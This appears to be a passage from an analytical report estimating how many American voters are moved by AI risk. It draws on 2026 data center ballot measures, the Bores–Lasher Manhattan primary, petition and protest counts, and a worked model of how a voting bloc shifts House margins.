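The harms that people worry about would affect how long such a group stayed together. Annenberg found party gaps of only nine points on privacy and children's safety, and the AI Policy Institute found a gap of five points on losing control of AI. The gap on the environment was 21 points. A movement built around data centers and their pollution could draw on more anger in the short run, but it would probably attract mostly Democrats, who already vote for Democratic candidates.

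## What ballot measures and candidate races show

In November 2026, communities in ten states voted on local limits on data centers, and supporters of limits won almost every time. Candidates who campaigned on AI had a more mixed record. The best-known supporter of AI safety rules lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan by about four points, to an opponent who had backed the same rules.

Election results avoid some weaknesses of polls. Officials count every ballot, so the results have no sampling error and don't depend on who agrees to answer a survey. Voters are also making a real decision. But ballots don't record voters' reasons, and a vote for a candidate reflects views on a party, a record, a personality and dozens of policies at once.

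### The local votes on data centers

The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 46 of the 47 local measures Lundry counted on 3 November. It took about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, and about 77% in the median contest.

Other counts are lower. *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's count of 41, and *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) also lists 41. Compared with Lundry's tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), Ballotpedia's list has four fewer moratoriums in Maine, one fewer ban and one fewer advisory vote. Small Maine votes are easy to miss because the state doesn't report local questions. The tracker got those counts from each town. Both lists have the same single measure on which voters didn't favor limits, so they differ in which votes they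 include, not in the results.

In local votes on data centers, about 73% of all voters rejected them. Mahoney (2026) reports 77% in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, which matches Lundry's median, a measure that gives a village as much weight as a city.

In 13 of the contests, a yes vote meant allowing data centers, and all 13 measures failed. In the other 34, a yes vote meant restricting them, and 33 passed. People sometimes vote no on a measure because they find it confusing, but that can't explain these results.

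The size of the majority depended on what the measure would do:

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for the restricting side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Rule about procedure that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

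The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required large data centers seeking a tax break to post a bond first, and it passed with 87%.

Lundry's explanation is that voters reject a data center they can picture but are less sure about approving a procedure. Opposition was nearly as high in binding votes on specific projects as in advisory votes, which suggests that people didn't oppose data centers in advisory votes only because those votes have no legal force. In Ashville, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to overturn the village's agreement with a developer for two data centers and a gas plant.

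Procedural rules also affect more than data centers. In Sprigg Township, Ohio, residents could get a say over a planned data center only by adopting zoning, which would also restrict what they could do with their own land. The zoning measure passed with 53% of 627 ballots. Some of the 47% who voted no may have disliked zoning more than the data center.

These averages compare different communities, so they can't isolate the effect of the type of measure. All seven moratoriums were in Maine, and one town, Harwood, North Dakota, lowers the average for procedural rules from 57% to 51%. The restricting side's only defeat was in Harwood, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved.

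The communities that voted weren't typical either. According to Mahoney, more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so many of these places already had enough opponents to organize a petition. Even so, the 73% is close to the 76% of voters nationally who said in the exit poll that they opposed a data center in their community. The measures are therefore good evidence that the opposition in polls is real.

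### Why a landslide doesn't measure priority

A ballot measure lets people vote on data centers separately from everything else they care about. The hypothetical bookkeeper in Ohio could vote to ban data centers from her town and, on the same ballot, vote for a Republican who wants to build them everywhere else. Her vote on the ban shows which side she is on, but a town full of people like her would pass the ban in a landslide without any candidate losing a vote over it.

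A vote in Wilmington, Ohio, shows how hard it is to infer intensity from a ballot result. In February the city council approved four rezonings, covering about 546 acres, for data centers, and residents gathered signatures to put all four on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezonings in November. They may have felt strongly enough to come out against a project that was already in trouble, or they may have come to vote for a senator and a governor and voted on the rezonings while they were there.

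Turnout would be better evidence of whether data centers were a priority for voters. If they were, turnout should have risen more in towns with a measure than in similar towns without one. Researchers could also count the voters who chose a senator but left the data center question blank. If few did, that would at least suggest most voters had an opinion.

The measures also have little to do with AI risk in the narrow sense. A company that can't build in Wilmington can train the same AI system in another county. Someone who wanted faster AI development but a quiet neighborhood would have had good reason to vote for a ban.

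Local candidate elections come closer to measuring how much voters prioritize an issue, because voters have to reject a person and not just a project. Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026) reports that four city council members in the St. Louis area lost their seats over their support for a $6 billion data center, and two in Independence, Missouri, lost theirs after backing a tax break for one. It also reports that in Edgecombe County, North Carolina, David Batts told commissioners who had approved a data center near his home that he would run against them, then defeated a four-term incumbent in the Democratic primary.

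These cases show that approving a data center can end a local politician's career. They don't show how often this happens, because journalists have less reason to write about council members who approved a data center and won again. Turnout in local elections is also usually low, so a group of angry residents far too small to decide a Senate race can decide a local one.

### Ohio, Texas and the national swing

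In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers in Ohio". According to Newsweek, another of his ads accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. Husted sponsored a bill to stop data centers from passing the cost of grid upgrades on to households, but it failed. In August, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee reportedly wrote in a memo that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, cited by Trapnell, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

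Brown won by about five points. He had also run for the Senate in Ohio in 2024, before data centers became a major issue, and lost by between three and four points. His margin improved by nearly nine points.

Democrats improved almost everywhere, though. Republicans won the national House vote by between two and three points in 2024, while Democrats led by nine in the *National Pre-election Study* just before the 2026 election. That is an improvement of 11 or 12 points, more than Brown's. The comparison is rough, because the nine-point lead comes from a poll and Brown had a different opponent in 2026. He had also done much better than his party in 2024, which left him fewer voters to win over. Still, Brown's gain was not unusually large, so data centers aren't needed to explain it.

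In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals. Abbott had grown more skeptical of data centers by then, so they differed less on the issue than they would have a year earlier. Democrats also took control of the Texas House. Bonatesta reports that by 5 November they had gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide, including 19 in Indiana and 18 in Missouri, while Republicans had made no net gain in any chamber. A swing that broad could have elected Hinojosa whatever she said about data centers. Comparing her results with those of Texas Democrats who rarely mentioned data centers would help show whether her promise made a difference.

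Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, argues that data centers had a local effect, citing New Jersey's 2nd congressional district, where Democrats won unexpectedly. Data centers may well have mattered there, but a national swing of this size produces many surprises, and people can usually find a local issue to explain each one afterward.

The Senate losses don't fit a simple story about AI either. Newsweek rated only two of the five defeated Republican senators as AI boosters.

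### Democrats who advertised on data centers

Midterm advertising about data centers totaled $173 million, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). Newsweek puts anti-data center advertising by Democratic campaigns and their allies at $140 million. An Absecon Group analysis found that more than 700 candidates had run digital ads about data centers by late September (Greenwood, 2026, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads*).

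In *The AI Election* (2026), the advocacy group Tech Oversight, which wants tighter control of large technology companies, found Democratic ads about holding those companies accountable in 136 races for Congress or governor. It had counted two ads mentioning "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. The group argues that campaigns test their messages before paying to air them, so more than 130 campaigns must have concluded independently that this one worked.

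The campaigns may not have been so independent, since campaigns hire many of the same consultants and copy one another. A message can become popular before anyone knows whether it wins votes. The most common ads in Tech Oversight's count linked technology companies to living costs or corruption, while a smaller number warned about the dangers of AI.

Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. This pattern is hard to interpret. The article doesn't give figures or say how it measured "worse". If it compared vote shares, the comparison has a serious selection problem, because candidates chose whether to run these ads. Democrats in safe seats have little need to advertise, and Tech Oversight notes that the races with technology ads included some of the most competitive.

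Suppose 200 Democrats run for the House and half of them advertise about data centers. In this invented example, the ads add one point to a candidate's vote in every kind of district:

| Average Democratic vote | Advertised about data centers | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Close districts | 51% (80 candidates) | 50% (20 candidates) |
| Safe districts | 66% (20 candidates) | 65% (80 candidates) |
| All districts | 54% | 62% |

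The candidates who advertised did eight points worse on average even though the ads helped them, because most of them were in harder districts.

Selection can also bias the result in the ads' favor. If campaigns ran these ads mainly where their own polling showed local anger about data centers, their candidates should have had an advantage before anyone saw an ad, and the comparison would wrongly credit the ads with it. Without knowing how the campaigns chose where to run the ads, we can't tell whether Reason's comparison understates or overstates their effect.

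Blue Rose's randomized tests deserve more weight. In them, messages about data centers raised support for Democrats, but by less than a typical political message did. So data center ads probably did Democrats no harm, but other messages would have been a better use of the time and money.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Data center races are a poor test of support for AI safety rules. The Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, was a more direct test. Alex Bores, a member of the State Assembly, had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law, and he made AI regulation his main campaign issue. NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* called the race "one of the purest tests of voter sentiment on AI" in 2026.

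Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, beat Bores 39% to 35% on 23 June, after AI-linked committees and a crypto billionaire spent about $18 million for Bores and about $8 million against him, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026).

Leading the Future paid for the attacks on Bores. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that the group opposed him because of his AI legislation. His support came largely from groups partly funded by Anthropic and from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who had invested in Anthropic.

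The race was a weaker test than it looked because the two leading candidates, Bores and Lasher, had similar positions on AI, so a voter who cared only about AI safety could have chosen either. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). Together, the two won 74% of the vote.

The money also made it harder to tell who was on which side. City & State (2026) reports that Lasher and Jack Schlossberg, who finished third, both accused Bores in a televised debate of being beholden to the AI industry. Lasher said he would be better at regulating AI because he was "not backed by any of the big AI companies" (quoted in NOTUS). Voters could therefore have opposed Bores because they disliked AI companies.

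Voters had plenty of other reasons to choose between Lasher and Bores. City & State describes a contest between Lasher's West Side and Bores's East Side. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and of Governor Kathy Hochul. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help him, according to Fortune (2026). Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that the candidates' views on Israel were a key focus.

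No pollster appears to have published a survey asking voters in the district whether AI affected their choice. AARP (2026), an organization for older Americans, commissioned a survey of 416 registered Democrats aged 50 and over about three weeks before the primary. When asked which of 11 issues was most important to their vote, 49% chose threats to democracy, and no other issue got more than 9%. AI wasn't on the list, so the poll can't show how it would have ranked, but about half of these voters already had a top issue that has little to do with AI.

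Another poll, conducted by Emerson College Polling in mid-May, gives some indirect reason to doubt that Bores's supporters were mainly AI-risk voters. Men favored Bores over Lasher by 27% to 19%, while women favored Lasher by 24% to 15%. Women are more worried about AI than men in national surveys, so if that worry had been driving support for Bores, he should have done better among women than among men. However, the whole sample was only 425 people, so the results for each sex are imprecise, and men and women may have differed on other things.

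Bores's allies emphasize how far he rose. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports AI regulation, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported an early Leading the Future poll that had Bores at 11%. A poll for another candidate, George Conway, also had Bores at 11%. By the time of Emerson's poll, he was at 20%.

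The attacks may well have helped Bores by making him famous. But $18 million of support would raise the profile of almost any candidate, and a third of the voters in Emerson's poll were still undecided. Had they split the same way as everyone else, Bores would have reached 29% without becoming any more popular. Voters may also have backed him because they resented outside money, which isn't the same as wanting strict limits on AI.

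Brad Carson chairs Public First, the Anthropic-backed network of committees that supported Bores. Before the vote, he told NOTUS that a very narrow loss would prove there was political support for AI regulation, but he also warned against reading too much into the result. The warning is more convincing, because a candidate with Bores's money, Assembly record and local base might have won 35% on another issue, and no one can rerun the race without AI to find out.

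Even the voters Bores won over because of AI might not be AI-risk voters in the narrow sense. He wanted companies to be open about their safety testing, but he also proposed taxing their use of AI and protecting children. When he explained to NOTUS why people would care, he gave the example of a child whose mental health suffered because of a chatbot. The electorate was also unusual. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* describes the district as one of the wealthiest in the country.

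### Other races with AI money

Most other primaries entered by AI-funded committees are even less informative, because the committees usually back incumbents, who nearly always win. Leading the Future endorsed two Democratic members of Congress, Val Hoyle of Oregon and Rob Menendez of New Jersey, and both won their primaries, according to Gizmodo. Both would probably have won anyway, and a committee that backs likely winners can build an impressive record without affecting any results.

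Chow reports that committees favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories in the November elections. In South Carolina, Darlene Graham received $4.5 million in AI money but lost her Senate seat. It was a bad year for Republicans regardless of their funding, so her defeat isn't much evidence that voters punished her for taking the money.

Some ads did attack candidates over AI money. One in Tech Oversight's collection criticized Laurie Buckhout, a candidate in North Carolina's 1st district, for support she received from an AI-funded committee. Together with the attacks on Bores, it suggests that campaigns in very different places thought voters would dislike a candidate with AI backing. But many voters dislike candidates who take large sums from any industry, so these ads don't show whether the dislike is specific to AI.

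### Comparisons that would tell more

Comparing matched precincts would be a better way to measure the effect of data centers on voting. A precinct is the smallest area for which officials usually publish results, often with a few hundred or a few thousand voters. Researchers could pair each precinct near a proposed data center with one farther away that had voted similarly in the past and had residents of similar age, income and education. They would then compare how much the vote in each had changed since 2024.

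Suppose Democrats went from losing by 10 points to winning by 4 in precincts near proposed data centers, and from losing by 10 to a tie in the matched precincts. The first group moved 14 points and the second moved 10. The national swing and candidate quality should have affected both groups about equally, so the four-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of the local effect.

Places near data centers might have been moving toward Democrats for other reasons, since developers choose sites for cheap land and power. Researchers could check this by comparing how the same precincts voted in earlier elections. Voters farther away would also have seen the candidates' ads about data centers, so the four points would leave out any statewide effect of the issue.

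Comparing matched precincts can't reveal much about concern over losing control of AI, since nobody lives closer to that danger than anyone else. To measure that concern, researchers would need to interview voters, preferably a random sample from a voter file, the official list of registered voters. The file records who voted in each election but not whom they chose.

In New York's 12th district, a survey of this kind could have begun before most people had heard of Bores. Researchers would have asked a few thousand Democrats what they thought about AI safety rules, how much they cared and which candidate they preferred, then interviewed the same people after the primary. If those who cared most about AI had shifted toward Bores more than neighbors of the same age and sex who held similar views on Israel and Trump, AI would be a likely reason. Researchers could also have checked the voter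 file to see whether people who usually skip primaries voted in this one, and asked voters whether they knew that Lasher had backed the RAISE Act too.

The committees could have run an even stronger test. Bores's supporters could have mailed leaflets about something other than AI safety to a random fifth of the district's precincts, and leaflets about AI safety to the rest. Comparing the official results in the two groups would have shown how many extra votes the AI safety message won, at little added cost to an $18 million campaign.

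## Donations, membership and messages to lawmakers

Campaigns against superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform people at nearly every mental task, have collected more than 100,000 petition signatures and helped people send almost 200,000 messages to American officials. Their rallies draw far fewer people. PauseAI, which wants companies to stop developing more powerful systems, drew about 1,000 to what it called its largest rally. These counts are better evidence of intensity than survey answers are, because each act takes some time or money. But the campaigns themselves reported most of the counts, and many of the people involved can't vote in the United States.

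### Why the cost of an act matters

Telling a pollster that AI is frightening takes almost no effort. Signing a petition takes a minute, and writing to a legislator takes a few minutes with ready-made text or an hour without it. Donating takes money, attending a meeting or protest takes an evening or a day, and volunteering regularly takes many evenings. As an action requires more time or money, people who care only a little drop out. Battiston and colleagues found that most people who say they would sign a petition do not sign one.

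Suppose that among 1,000 adults, 700 are mildly worried about AI and 20 are intensely worried. The numbers who act might look like this:

| Act | Mildly worried | Intensely worried | Intensely worried, as a share of those who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "yes, I'm worried" in a poll | 700 | 20 | 3% |
| Sign a petition | 70 | 16 | 19% |
| Spend an evening at a meeting | 1 | 5 | 83% |

Nearly everyone at the meeting is intensely worried, but 15 of the 20 intensely worried people stayed at home. They may have small children, work nights or dislike meetings. So a count of people who give time or money includes fewer casual supporters, but it also misses most of the intensely worried people.

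People who give time or money to a cause also won't necessarily leave their party over it. A loyal Democrat can spend every weekend campaigning against AI companies and still vote for the Democrat in November, and someone who would leave her party over AI may never have signed a petition.

### Signatures on the superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on 22 October, and the statement had over 50,000 by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

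The Future of Life Institute has since published two different totals. The statement's website gives 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō's copy of the petition, while the institute's list of open letters gives 134,015. The lower number is probably older. The institute says it verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the names, so most signatures are probably from real people.

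The 134,015 signers could live anywhere, and the institute gives no breakdown by country. More than 100 million Americans usually vote in a midterm election, so even if all the signers were among them, they would make up little more than one voter in a thousand.

Signature totals from different petitions can't be added together either, because someone who signs one petition about AI is likely to sign the next. The totals also depend on who promotes each petition. Nobel laureates and well-known figures from the left and right backed the superintelligence statement. *Mandate AI Safety Regulations Before Capabilities Outpace Control*, a petition on the messaging service Resistbot, made a milder demand of the President and Congress and had 102 signers by early October 2026, about two weeks after it began. A drop in public interest in AI can't explain the roughly thousandfold difference in signatures.

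Candidates could learn more from a newer petition, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*. The campaign, run by online video creators, calls for an international slowdown and collects signers' ZIP or postal codes so that it can send each signature to the signer's representative. People outside the United States can also sign, but members of Congress could see from a count by district how many signers are their constituents. That number can't be inferred from the creators' 300 million subscribers, most of whom presumably subscribed to watch videos about something else.

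### Messages to lawmakers

ControlAI, an advocacy group that wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to their elected officials in the United States. This is the group's own count, and one person may have sent several messages. If each sender wrote to one representative and two senators, the messages came from about 65,000 people, or roughly 150 in the average House district of about 760,000 residents.

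Most people on ControlAI's British mailing list have not gone on to email a parliamentarian. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the group's mailing list has more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. The British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails, so at most about one in five had written, and fewer if some wrote more than once. The post estimates that these emails directly persuaded five to ten parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's campaign statement, or about one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

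Many of these messages probably took little effort. For example, 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that ControlAI helped write, gives callers a script for asking their representative to back a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their AI models. Reading a script aloud shows less commitment than composing a letter, and congressional staff seem to notice. ModernAction, a website that encourages people to contact Congress, says 92% of staff think individual messages influence undecided lawmakers, compared with 56% for form letters. The site has an interest in saying so, but the ranking is plausible.

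No survey of congressional offices appears to show what share of their mail and calls concerns AI. The closest substitute is a spring 2026 Punchbowl News survey, in which 6% of senior staffers put AI and data centers among voters' top three issues, compared with 14% for energy and 9% for crime. If people had been calling constantly about AI, more staffers would probably have chosen it.

But Punchbowl News asked staffers about Americans in general, not about the people who called their offices, and staffers can misjudge the public. Only 5% of staffers listed voting rights and protecting democracy, though the state of democracy was a leading issue in the November exit poll. They could have missed some concern about AI too.

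No pollster appears to have asked Americans whether they have contacted an official or given money because of AI. The best survey would first ask whether people had contacted an official about anything in the past year, and then ask them to say in their own words what it was about. If it only asked a yes-or-no question about AI, people who carelessly clicked "yes" could easily outnumber those who had actually contacted an official about it.

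### Donors and members

AI-focused political committees had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by June, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). We can learn almost nothing about voters from that total, because one billionaire giving $10 million adds as much to it as 100,000 people giving $100 each. The number of small donors to groups that support AI safety rules would be better evidence of a large constituency, but nobody appears to have published it.

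Campaigns only have to name donors who give more than $200, but ActBlue, the service that most Democratic candidates use to collect money online, reports every contribution to federal regulators. Researchers could therefore count the small donors who gave to Alex Bores's Manhattan campaign through ActBlue, then survey them about why they gave. The results would be better evidence of intensity than any of the petitions. They would also show how many of the donors lived in New York's 12th district, which matters because people anywhere in the country can donate.

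The protest groups' finances suggest that few people pay to support them. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts that group's costs at about £100,000 a year. A thousand members paying £100 a year each would cover this, but the group relied on PauseAI's international organization for money that was due to run out in mid-2026. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) also describes grassroots groups as very underfunded. Gates was appealing for money and may have exaggerated, but a movement with many small donors would have less need to appeal to a forum for AI researchers and their friends.

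PauseAI has said it has thousands of supporters and volunteers across more than 15 countries. The National Rifle Association, the best-known American gun rights group, claims several million dues-paying members in the United States alone. Even four million would be about 30 times the higher signature count for the superintelligence statement, and paying dues is a bigger commitment than signing. Both groups' figures are self-reported, and critics have long disputed the NRA's, but no plausible correction would close a gap that size.

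### Meetings and protests

Crowd counts are often unreliable. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI's British branch and other groups marched past the London offices of several AI companies. PauseAI (2026) put the crowd at more than 300 and called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalls marching with "thousands of other people". Organisers usually have a reason to overstate attendance, so PauseAI's lower count is probably close to the truth.

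American protests have been about as small or smaller, even in San Francisco, where an unusual number of people work on AI. Nearly 200 people marched to AI companies' offices there in March, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). About two dozen gathered outside a technology conference in September, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.

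The most ambitious American effort was a walkout on 20 October, two weeks before the midterms. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reports rallies in 50 cities and on college campuses, with about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office. If 50 rallies each drew that many, about 1,200 people took part nationwide. Rallies on large campuses may have been bigger, but even ten times as many people would be a small turnout for a national protest. The geographic spread is more impressive than the turnout, since Irreplaceable, the group behind the walkout, had existed only since August.

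PauseAI held its rally of about 1,000 people on 21 November, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Two weeks later, hundreds joined a London march against AI that the environmental group Extinction Rebellion had helped organize. The London marchers can put pressure on the British government, but almost none of them can vote in an American election.

Not everyone at these events can be counted as an AI-risk voter in the narrow sense. In Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, tells the London marchers that they have come with different concerns, including safety, labor, democracy and art. One sign outside OpenAI's office in October read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

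### Local groups against data centers

The opposition to data centers is far better organized. Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*, reports 833 groups in 49 states. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* found that the number of active groups more than doubled in the first three months of 2026, and that opponents collected nearly as many petition signatures in those months as in the second half of 2025.

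Data Center Watch is a project of the research firm 10a Labs, not of data center opponents, which makes its count of 833 groups more believable than a campaign's own. But it sells reports about the opposition, so it gains if developers find the subject alarming. A "group" could be anything from a Facebook page to an organization with officers and a lawyer. The 833 groups would have about 42,000 active members if they averaged 50 each, and more than 400,000 if they averaged 500.

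Most of these people presumably live near the project they oppose, so unlike the signers of an international petition, they can vote against the officials who approve it. Local groups are therefore the strongest evidence here of an organized constituency, but only if "AI-risk voters" is defined broadly.

A campaign about extinction couldn't simply take over these groups, either. ControlAI says it doesn't support policies that leave the risk of extinction untouched, such as data center moratoriums. A candidate could satisfy a resident who wants a data center gone without doing anything for an activist who wants superintelligence banned, and vice versa.

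### An active core too small for polls

Polls would miss a small activist movement even if it were growing quickly. The 65,000 people who may have written to lawmakers through ControlAI are about one in 4,000 American adults, so most polls of 1,000 people wouldn't include any of them. If their number grew tenfold and they all told Gallup that AI was the country's most important problem, they would add only about a quarter of a percentage point to its figure, and Gallup could still report less than 0.5%.

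Some counts suggest growth, but running totals of signatures and messages are poor evidence of it because they can never fall. The superintelligence statement passed 50,000 signatures soon after its launch, and its total would still be above that if hardly anyone had signed since. New signatures per month would be more informative. Protest attendance is better in this respect because it can fall.

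*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months. Starting from 300 people in February 2026, growth at that rate would bring attendance to about 730 in November and 100,000 around the start of 2031. The November rally drew 1,000 people, which was ahead of that pace if the two events are comparable. But the trend is based on a handful of protests and could easily end, and the crowds in San Francisco were smaller in the fall than in March.

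People who want a mass movement on AI risk don't claim to have one yet. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that "it isn't yet extremely important to them". Wiblin expects future AI incidents to change this suddenly. If that happens, the existing groups may matter more than their size suggests, because newly frightened people would have a group to join and a script to read to their representative.

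## Estimating the number of AI-risk voters

If AI-risk voters are 1% of the electorate and three in ten of them switch candidates because of AI, they change the margin in a typical House race by 0.6 percentage points. If they are 3% of the electorate, they change it by 1.8 points. Polls provide some basis for the 1% and 3% figures, but the three-in-ten switching rate is an assumption, because nobody appears to have measured it.

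### From voters to votes

A simple formula gives the effect of a bloc on the margin:

> Shift in margin (points) = 2 × bloc share × fraction who switch candidates + bloc share × fraction newly mobilised − the same two terms for voters on the other side

The bloc share is the percentage of all voters who are AI-risk voters. Switchers count twice because each one moves the margin by two votes.

Two poll results can stand in for the bloc share. In June, 1% of likely voters told Echelon Insights that AI was the country's biggest issue, and in the TrueDot survey that Lundry describes, 3% called data centers the most important issue in their vote. These figures include some people who would never leave their party over AI, and they leave out others who rank AI fifth but would switch over it because they are torn between the candidates. No poll shows which group is larger.

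The 30% combines two guesses. The first is that half of the AI-risk voters already support the candidate they agree with on AI. The second is that 60% of the other half know where the candidates stand and act on it, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The 60% is probably too high for 2026, given how similar the parties' positions on AI safety were.

In a district with 300,000 voters, the sums are:

| | 1% bloc | 3% bloc |
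|---|---|---|
| Members | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Switch candidates (30%, assumed) | 900 | 2,700 |
| Change in margin, in votes | 1,800 | 5,400 |
| Change in margin, in points | 0.6 | 1.8 |

A district of 300,000 voters is realistic. In The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*, which uses unofficial counts, total votes in the close House races range from about 250,000 in Arkansas's 2nd district to 368,000 in Michigan's 4th.

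The table leaves out turnout and opposition. Suppose AI also brings out members of the 1% bloc who would otherwise have stayed home, and that these extra voters equal 10% of the bloc. That adds 300 votes, for a total of 2,100. If voters who want faster AI development behave the same way and are 40% as numerous, roughly the ratio among the strongest answers in Demand Progress's 2025 poll on state AI laws, they offset 840 of those votes. The net change is 1,260 votes, or about 0.4 points.

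### How many House races were that close

Seven House races in 2026 had margins under 0.6 points, and 26 had margins under 1.8 points. Two of the 26, New York's 21st district and Colorado's 3rd, are borderline because their margins were slightly above 1.8 points in The Green Papers' early counts.

The assumed switching rate matters about as much as the size of the bloc. Each cell gives the shift in points, followed by the number of House races with a smaller margin:

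| | 10% switch | 30% switch | 50% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% bloc | 0.2 (4 races) | 0.6 (7 races) | 1.0 (13 races) |
| 3% bloc | 0.6 (7 races) | 1.8 (26 races) | 3.0 (about 40 races) |

A bloc could have changed the winner in fewer races than these counts include, because its favored candidate must otherwise have lost and the two candidates must differ on AI in a way that voters can see. If the bloc's favorite would have won anyway in about half of the 26 races, about 13 remain, before removing those in which the candidates sounded alike on AI.

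A bloc of this size also could not have changed control of the House in 2026. Democrats won at least 260 seats, including only nine of the 26 close races. Losing all nine would have left them with at least 251 seats, more than the 218 needed for a majority.

An AI-risk bloc might have changed control of the House in 2024. Republicans kept their majority by a combined 7,309 votes in three districts, according to Inside Elections' *The 7,309-Vote Election*. That is an average of about 2,400 votes per district, less than half of what the 3% bloc moves in the example but more than the 1% bloc does. The 1% bloc would have been large enough to change the result in Iowa's 1st district, where the Republican won by 799 votes out of 414,078, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. House margins of victory, 2024*.

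Very close races are weak evidence of any particular group's power, though. Inquisitr's *Jake Johnson defeats Brad Finstad, giving Democrats 260 House seats, AP projects* (2026) reports that the Democrat in Minnesota's 1st district won by 317 votes out of about 325,000. He would have lost if 159 of his voters had chosen his opponent. If 30% of a group switched, the group would have needed only 530 people, or about one voter in 600, to change the result. Almost any group in the district could therefore claim to have decided the race, including many that nobody considers a voting bloc.

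### Why 23% can't go into the formula

NBC's exit poll found that 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote. At the same 30% switching rate, these voters would have moved the margin by 2 × 23 × 0.3 = 13.8 points. Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points, so the issue would account for nearly the whole margin, leaving almost nothing to be explained by prices, the war in Iran or President Trump.

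Larger shares of voters called corruption and the cost of living crucial, so the same calculation would give each of those two issues a shift of more than 13.8 points. Together the three issues would have moved the margin by over 41 points. Adding the shifts this way can count one voter's switch up to three times, because a voter can call all three issues crucial.

Choosing AI over every other issue is a fairly demanding test, and 30% of the 3% who do so might switch their vote. It is a mistake to apply that rate to the 23% who call AI crucial, because a loyal partisan can easily call an issue crucial without changing her vote. If only 4% of the 23% switched, they would move the margin by 1.8 points, the same as the 3% bloc.

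Applying the wording effect from TrueDot's experiment would cut NBC's 23% of voters to roughly 13%. If nine in ten of those people wanted limits on data centers and 5% on each side switched, the net shift would be about 1.1 points. If 10% switched, it would be 2.1 points. The result depends almost entirely on the switching rate, which the exit poll didn't measure, so the 23% adds little to the estimate.

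### The narrow sense

The 3% figure is about data centers, so it can only be an estimate of AI-risk voters in the broad sense. In another Echelon Insights question, 62% of respondents opposed building a data center in their community "to power artificial intelligence," while 53% opposed one that would power services such as online searches and video streaming. AI seems to add to the opposition, but most of it would remain without AI.

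The 1% is a better starting point for the narrow sense. In The Argument's poll, about a third of the voters who put AI among their top two issues said it was likely to cause human extinction. If the same proportion holds among people who put AI first, the narrow bloc is about 0.33% of voters, or 1,000 people in the example district. If 30% of them switch, the margin moves by 600 votes, or 0.2 points.

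About 119 million people voted for the House in 2026, so 0.33% would be roughly 400,000 AI-risk voters in the narrow sense, spread across the country. This estimate is very rough. The pollster rounded the 1% to a whole number, so the unrounded share in that sample could have been anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. Rounding alone therefore gives a range of 200,000 to 600,000 voters.

### Why primaries magnify a small bloc

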